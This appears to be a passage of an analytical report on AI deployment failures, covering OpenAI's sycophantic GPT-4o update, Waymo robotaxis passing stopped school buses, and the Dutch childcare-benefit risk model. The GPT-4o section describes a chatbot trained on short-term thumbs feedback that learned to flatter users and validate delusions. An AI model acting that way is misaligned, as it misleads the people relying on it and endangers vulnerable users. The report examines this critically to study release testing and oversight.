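An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model drafts an honest answer and a flattering one about the cereal cafe. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Which answer gets the higher total score depends on how much weight the thumbs signal has.

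| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If either of two changes to the training would raise the weight from 20% to 30% on its own, the honest answer still wins with just one of them. With both changes the flattering answer wins, so engineers who tested them one at a time would miss the problem.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour flattery partly because people give them right away. The future cafe owner rates the answer within seconds but finds out a year later whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on this kind of short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models learning to look preferable to their evaluators without giving better answers.

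OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### The decision to launch

The updated model went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on prepared questions | Generally good |
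| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it slightly off |
| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs, preferences between answers, and usage | Users liked it |

The last of these is an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI called this version HH internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and four said that trial users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

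The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI chose the good measurements over the testers' unease and launched the update, which it called the wrong decision a week later.

The two accounts differ on how much the company knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees, however, the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a specific warning about the problem.

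OpenAI could have held the update back to investigate its testers' doubts, even if most such warnings are false alarms, because a delay would have done little harm. People would have kept using the previous version of ChatGPT for another few weeks, whereas a delay to the sepsis alarm might have led to deaths. Still, the decision to release is easier to condemn in hindsight. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and testers may well have had doubts about some that turned out fine. Nobody outside the company knows how often a tester's unease predicts a real fault.

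### From release to rollback

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI starts the release.
- **Friday 25 April:** The release is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces that the update has improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality".
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April:** Users complain of absurd flattery while OpenAI monitors early use. By Sunday the company concludes that something is wrong, and late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.
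- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** It publishes its first account.
- **Friday 2 May:** It publishes the second, longer account.

OpenAI responded quickly, and few of the systems in this report were as easy to withdraw. But a rollback can't undo anything people did on the software's advice.

Withdrawing the update did not end the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March with gains in maths, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

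### How a model can pass every test and still be unfit

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

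More of the same testing would not have helped. The rule of three gives an upper limit on a failure rate after a run of trials without failures, but only for failures that the trials could reveal. A model that answers three thousand maths questions correctly might still encourage someone to stop seeing their family. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users, such as someone asking for help with an attack, but sycophancy mainly endangers people who mean no harm and ask for ordinary advice.

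A sycophancy test can be simple. A tester can ask the model questions with known answers, ask them again after stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. The test has to include cases where the right response is to disagree. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone doesn't measure sycophancy, because many of those users may have been right.

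Fitness for use is also harder to show for a general-purpose chatbot than for a sepsis alarm, because the chatbot has no single task. OpenAI said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Users had taken up this use on their own, and the release tests did not yet adequately cover it.

### Whether a staged release would have caught it

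In a *staged release*, a company expands a system's use in steps, each depending on the results of the last. OpenAI's trial on a small share of users was already a first stage, and HH did well in it. More stages with the same measures would probably have produced the same result on a larger scale, because people liked being flattered.

Harm could even register as success on these measures, because someone who slips into a delusion and talks to the chatbot for hours every day counts as a returning user and presses thumbs-up. OpenAI had some warning of such cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company did not see how common these conversations were, because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation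 material, and not yet for psychological distress.

Still, a slower release would probably have helped with this update. The complaints came within a day or two, mostly from vocal users. If OpenAI had given HH to 5% of users for a week, 25 million people would have had it. Many of them would surely have complained, and the other 475 million would never have received it. A staged release only works if complaints can stop the next stage even when the averages look good. Utah's trial of AI that renews and issues prescriptions, covered later, sets numerical limits for its stages.

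Rare harms are harder to detect. After August 2025 OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If an update raised that share by a fifth, the expected number of such users in a trial of 10,000 people would rise from seven to about eight, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI would need roughly 600,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That number was only about 0.12% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

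A large trial can also be too short. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two plaintiffs who say that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic. A trial lasting a week or two would miss an effect that slow. To detect it, OpenAI would have to keep comparing versions after launch, which would mean analysing very private conversations, and that has its own drawbacks.

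### What OpenAI changed, and how newer models compare

On 2 May OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (made-up information), deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
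- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates before launch
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The commitment on blocking launches matters most, because following it would have reversed the April decision to release the update. But it depends on OpenAI's internal judgment, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps it when a popular update is ready for release. Volunteer testers would probably have caught the problem with HH, since enthusiasts disliked it immediately. Such testers are less likely to reveal harm to vulnerable people, who may not volunteer or recognise the problem.

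The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating. That October, Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, according to Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

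These results are encouraging, but they concern crises, not sycophancy in general. A model could handle a suicidal user well and still praise a terrible business plan. The results also don't cover later models, such as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

The commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI responded by letting customers choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message was linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If OpenAI rewards its product teams for daily use, it is again relying on a measure that sycophancy improves.

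### The lawsuits

People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have filed dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued for wrongful death, alleging that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. Two legal groups filed seven more suits in California that November. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and product liability, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the plaintiffs argue OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures.

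On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint accuses the company and Altman of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to affirm whatever users tell it because longer conversations bring in more money and training data.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Each filed in its own state's courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives harmful medical advice and encourages self-harm and violence. Arizona's complaint calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", according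 to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, particularly for young people.

OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some of the allegations may concern earlier events. Texas and California have also sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported California's suit on 17 November.

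These are all allegations. When the eight states sued, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) noted that their claims had not been proven in court, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described them as allegations on 4 December.

The April update can account for very little of the alleged harm, because it was in general use for only about five days. According to Florida's complaint, Adam Raine died on the day Altman gave a talk in mid-April, before the update. The shooting at Florida State University, which the complaint also links to ChatGPT, happened on 17 April, a week before the release. Harm that built up over months must have involved other versions as well.

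Florida's complaint blurs this distinction. It lists Raine and four others as users of GPT-4o, then quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed" towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", although OpenAI was describing only the April update. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates supports the plaintiffs better, because it covers the March version that OpenAI restored.

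The claims of hurried testing also concern a different release, GPT-4o's original launch in spring 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. According to the complaint, OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, later conceded that the process had been "squeezed". Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the April 2025 testing as rushed. That testing was flawed because it didn't cover sycophancy, and another month of the same tests would not have fixed this.

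It is harder to tell whether GPT-4o in general caused serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The conversation logs are stronger evidence, because they record what the chatbot wrote to people who were plainly in distress. They can show that an answer was dangerous, but not what the person would have done without it.

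The state suits depend less than the wrongful death suits on whether ChatGPT's sycophancy caused anyone's death. To show deception under Florida law, the state needs a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, so it could win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

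## Waymo's driverless cars and stopped school buses

OpenAI withdrew its April update from all users at once. A driverless taxi company can also respond to a fault by not running its cars on the streets, at the times or in the weather where the fault appears. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has restricted its cars in this way because of flooded roads and freeway construction zones. It refused to do so in Austin, Texas, when its cars kept driving past school buses that had stopped for children.

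Driverless taxis delegate almost all authority to software, which steers and brakes with no driver to overrule it. When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers in all 50 states must then wait, since a child may be about to cross. Vehicles other than the buses struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to a federal figure in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

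### Violations before and after the remedy

Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations by Waymo cars between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). An incident there on 22 September prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. The car continued down the other side of the bus, past the extended stop sign.

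The Austin school district, which has cameras on every bus, found more violations. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of two things. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused the problem on its own. Then, in August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

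This fault seems to explain only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the earliest from 25 September. Austin alone had 19 violations, so at least seven there appear to have had another cause. Atlanta's violations began in May, before the release.

Waymo installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, along with other changes to how its cars behave around school buses. In a letter to the company on 20 November, the district's lawyers pointed out that five violations had occurred after Waymo's assurance of 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

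Those five violations were weaker evidence than the district supposed, because they all happened before 17 November, when some cars may still have had the old software. The next violation was harder to attribute to old software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school* (2025) reports that Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem, and that a Waymo car illegally passed another bus on 1 December. The district asked again, and says the company "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations". Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

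On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Owners normally take recalled cars to a garage, but Waymo owns all of these cars and had already updated them. The filing officially recorded the defect and its remedy but did not change how the cars drove.

More violations followed in Austin on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the district's count to 24. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, began investigating on 23 January. It later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). Atlanta's count had reached nine by late January, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

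On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. The agency wrote that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, but it gave no total. If its count includes the 25 violations that Austin and Atlanta recorded before that date, at least 26 happened afterwards, far more than the ten or so that the two districts and the NTSB have made public. The period after the remedy was much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could have happened then even if the remedy helped.

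Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is good evidence that something eventually worked. Austin's schools were probably open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. At the district's original rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been 30 in that time. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation make it unlikely that the rate was still above about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the original.

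But citations only cover violations that somebody recorded, and probably few districts watched as closely as Austin. The months without recorded violations also came after the remedy had failed, so they are evidence for whatever Waymo changed later. Austin had five violations in the eight weeks after 17 November. Excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, there would have been about eight at the old rate, and a drop from eight to five could well be chance.

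### The remote worker who answered "No"

When a Waymo car is unsure about something, it can send a question to *remote assistance*, a service in which a distant person gives the car information or advice. That person does not steer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, sets out what happened on the morning of 12 January:

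1. A school bus heading west on a wide, undivided Austin street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
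5. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's favour, its car initially obeyed the law when four other drivers did not, and it moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer.

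The agent could not have made the car any safer, because it had already stopped. When a bus's signals are on, the best an agent can do is leave a stopped car where it is. If Waymo's cars stop for 1,000 buses with flashing lights and agents review each stop, agents who are right 99% of the time will send ten cars past. Cars that waited until the stop arm folded back would pass none. The agent's answer helps only when the signals are off, by preventing an unnecessary delay for the car and the traffic behind it. So for a stopped car, this arrangement keeps traffic moving, even though it looks like human oversight.

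A safer design could keep the car stopped after a "Yes" and release it after a "No" only if the car's own cameras also showed no flashing lights or extended arm. The drawback is that cars would block some lanes when the software misread a parked bus.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong, or reported what the agent could see and for how long. The four vehicles that had already driven past may have made the bus look inactive. If so, the drivers' errors contributed to the agent's, and the agent was a less independent check than someone 1,000 miles away might seem to be. Waymo could measure its agents' reliability by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work.

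In its information request of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) had already asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote worker could use to decide that a car may proceed past a stopped school bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the deadline as 20 January, eight days after the agent answered "No". School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote workers.

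The January incident also helps explain why the remedy did not end the violations. Waymo had corrected software that made a car drive on to avoid blocking a bus. In this case, the car drove on because a worker in Michigan had given it a wrong answer, a cause the correction did not address. A dangerous behaviour can have several causes, so fixing the first one engineers find does not show that the behaviour will stop.

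### The argument from average safety

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. NPR cites company figures from December 2025 showing 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes overall, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

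These are the company's own numbers, but NPR notes that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmarks would predict, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is still falling.

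The cars also kept detecting people while they passed the buses, and no collision resulted. A crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 suggests that such detection can reduce the harm from a crash. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the company's model indicates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time.

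The district's request would have kept Waymo's cars off the road for just over eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Many of the passengers would have ridden with human drivers instead, and some of those drivers would have crashed.

Neither side published an estimate of how these risks compare, but we can make a rough one. Drivers used to pass Austin's school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year, according to a Waymo statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in*. About one American in 340 lives in Austin, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 3.4 million violations a year. Vehicles kill an average of 3.6 children a year near school buses, or about one per million violations. At that rate, Waymo's 24 violations carried a combined risk of about 0.000024 deaths. US drivers kill about one person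 per 80 million miles, so they create the same risk in roughly 2,000 miles, a distance Waymo's national fleet drove about every ten minutes.

The estimate could be wrong by a large factor. A Waymo violation may be more or less dangerous than a typical one, cameras miss some violations, and crash data are less informative about deaths than about injuries. But even if each violation were a hundred times as dangerous as estimated, 200,000 miles of human driving would create the same risk. If the shutdown had shifted more than a few hundred thousand miles of driving to humans, it would probably have endangered more people than it protected. Waymo therefore had a reasonable case for refusing the request as the district made it.

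Waymo's other claim, that its cars also did better than people around school buses, is much weaker. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, saying the November update had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". By mid-January the Austin district had cited more than 7,000 vehicles that school year, and Waymo's 24 citations were about one in 290 of the total. So Waymo did worse than other drivers if its cars made up less than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That seems likely, because its whole US fleet was only about 3,000 cars, spread over several cities. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse.

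An assistant chief of the district's police made a different comparison, telling Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Most drivers in Austin get no such citation in any given semester, so most cited drivers would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing. The figure therefore doesn't show that people learn from a citation while Waymo does not.

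The average also describes past driving, and the software changes. The August release made the cars worse around school buses, and the driving record of earlier versions didn't show that this would happen. Unlike one person's bad habit, a new fault can spread through the whole fleet within weeks, because every car gets the same release. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* cites a June 2026 CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated.

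A good average safety record helps show whether Waymo's cars should be on the road at all, but the district had not asked for them to leave. If a company can keep its cars out of the one situation they handle badly, their safety elsewhere doesn't justify leaving them in it. The decision should depend on how much useful driving would also be lost, and stopping for eight hours a day would have meant losing a lot.

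### Taking one situation out of service

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. NHTSA's definition includes places, times of day, weather and features of the road. A *temporary restriction* narrows this domain while the company fixes a fault, and a *fleet-wide halt* takes all of the company's cars off the road. A halt makes sense if the fault could show up anywhere or if nobody knows its cause. A restriction keeps most of the service running, but it works only if the company can recognise the excluded conditions before a car meets them.

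Waymo has responded quite differently to three faults:

| Fault | What Waymo did first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | Changed the software and kept driving at school hours | Violations continued until at least March 2026 |
| Entering floodwater on faster roads, April 2026 | Restricted where and when cars drive, on the day of the event | Paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
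| Entering freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Restricted freeway driving until it had addressed the causes | Began to resume on 25 June; three cars entered a closed zone on 5 November |

The flood case shows that a company can restrict its cars quickly. On 20 April an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent remedy. Floods are hard to forecast street by street, which may be why these restrictions were not enough.

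The construction-zone case resembles the school-bus case more closely, because the first remedy also failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software, made more remote assistance available and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. After the 5 November incident, and another the next day in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars kept driving on ordinary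 streets.

School buses should be easier to avoid than floods, since they run on fixed routes at fixed times. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have avoided buses by using the apps that track them, or put safety drivers in the cars, and says that as far as he knows it did neither. Either measure would have interrupted far less driving than a shutdown of eight hours a day. Waymo's average safety record justified keeping the service open, and probably justified rejecting the district's proposed shutdown hours, but not carrying on without any narrower limit after 1 December, when the company had evidence that its remedy had not worked.

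### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides a broad claim into smaller, testable ones. For school buses in Austin, the smaller claims might be that the car detects the bus, recognises its signals, stops, stays stopped until the signals end, and gets correct answers from remote assistance agents. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as track tests with real buses, simulations or a measured error rate for the agents.

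Crash statistics could not replace that evidence, because a car can pass hundreds of stopped buses without hitting anyone. Waymo would also have to list in the argument the events that would invalidate it. The August release undermined the evidence that cars stay stopped, so Waymo should have repeated those tests before the release reached the fleet. The answer from Michigan undermined the claim about remote assistance. In each case, Waymo would have to fix the argument or exclude school buses from the operational design domain until it could.

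Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company's next announcement that it has fixed a problem. A safety case helps if outsiders can examine it, because they can then check the new evidence for the claim that failed.

### What US and UN rules require

No federal agency has to approve a driverless system before it carries passengers. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not pre-approve new technologies, and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting its standards. Koopman proposes adding federal tests for behaviour such as stopping for school buses. He concedes that passing these tests would not prove a system safe, but says they would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road.

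Federal powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report and remedy it. NHTSA can demand information, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation and about $139 million for a related series. If it decides a remedy is inadequate, it can order the company to do more. Opening a recall query does not take any car off the road, and NHTSA opened this one eleven months after the first known violation that followed the remedy. Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defects office, asked early on, in an email of 24 November 2025, whether Waymo had stopped driving at school hours or planned to. The NTSB will issue recommendations, which are not binding.

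Each state decides whether driverless cars may operate on its roads. California requires permits for driverless testing and for public service, and it can restrict a permit immediately, as it did for freeways. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles and allows the state to suspend that authorisation. Koopman, writing in early 2026, saw no sign that any state regulator had acted against Waymo over the school buses. He suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop driving or to keep its cars out of the situation where the violations occur.

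Under the UN's vehicle rules, which apply in countries including Japan and most of Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before it is sold. The authority can withdraw approval if the manufacturer does not correct a fault. A draft global regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party endorsed in January 2026, would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. The United States does not use this approval system and would not have to adopt the regulation. In Austin, Waymo itself decided to keep driving at school hours after a remedy failed.

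## Risk scoring in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Waymo's software, which drove the cars itself, the Dutch tax authority's risk model only chose which benefit applications officials would examine by hand. The officials then decided. The model was used from 2013 to 2019. Between 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay childcare benefit over trivial mistakes, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The common description of the scandal as a case of an algorithm ruining lives is only partly right.

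### The benefit and the model

Dutch parents who work or study can have the state pay part of the cost of registered childcare. The share ranges from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The authority pays in advance and works out the final entitlement afterwards, so parents who received too much have to pay some back. The model was supposed to catch mistakes before large overpayments built up.

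*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the risk-scoring model worked. Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It gave more weight to features that separated the two groups well. Each month, before payments went out, it gave every new or changed application for childcare or rent benefit a score from 0 to 1. More than 90% scored below 0.2. Officials examined as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

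For childcare, the features included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of care, and the distance between home and nursery. A small parental contribution often raised the score, and so did lacking Dutch nationality. Someone with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry said it included nationality because of a fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013 and because, in officials' experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes.

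In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had already dropped nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. But Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) disclosed another feature linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which staff had included to estimate how long the person had lived in the Netherlands.

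A high score delayed the payment on a new application, sometimes for months. Amnesty International describes this as a suspension of benefits, but according to the ministry, parents who already received the benefit kept their old amount and waited only for the increase they requested. The delay took effect before any official had looked at the file, so it was the one decision the authority delegated to the model. An official could then ask for documents and approve, reduce or stop the benefit.

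The benefits service later studied what happened to the people its model selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Eerste Kamer, 2024) counts about 26,000 selected applications for childcare benefit and 67,000 for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them.

That looks like a good positive predictive value, but it depends on what counted as an error. Officials sometimes cut a benefit because a parent had not sent a document, or because the office had failed to record it. The model was then trained on these decisions as new examples of incorrect applications, so it was partly learning which parents would fail a strict paperwork check. Staff also added some randomly chosen applications to the examples. This would have reduced the problem but not removed it, because officials judged those applications by the same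 strict standard.

### What the reviewing official could see

The official was not told why the model had selected a case. The tax authority admitted this to the data protection authority, and the finance ministry added in 2021 that reviewers did not know the score either. Amnesty International reports the same thing but relies on the data protection authority's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

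However, the ministry disclosed in a 2022 letter that the service had also given the scores to a team that screened reports of abuse, and that this team could pass them on to fraud investigators and officials doing manual reviews. Some reviewers may therefore have seen a score, though still without the reasons for it.

The officials knew that the files they were reviewing had been marked as risky, but not why, so they could not dismiss a bad reason. Suppose the model flagged a mother because her child's nursery was 12 kilometres from home. An official who knew that could have seen that the nursery was next door to her job and closed the file. Without the reason, the official had to check everything, and every extra document was another chance for something to be missing. Hiding the score itself can still be sensible, because a reviewer who sees 0.95 may look for a reason to refuse.

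Parliament's first inquiry, in 2020, concentrated on how the authority treated parents and called the injustice unprecedented. The second, in 2024, also examined the model. According to the summary in the Eerste Kamer study, the second inquiry found that nobody had corrected the model statistically for bias, and that the authority had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

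Until late 2019 the benefits service applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. If a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, or a signature was missing from the childcare contract, an official could stop the benefit and reclaim all of it.

Two hypothetical families each use €15,000 of childcare in a year. One has a low income and receives benefits covering 90% of the cost, while the other has a high income and receives a third. Each family misreads an invoice and pays €250 too little of its own share.

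| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
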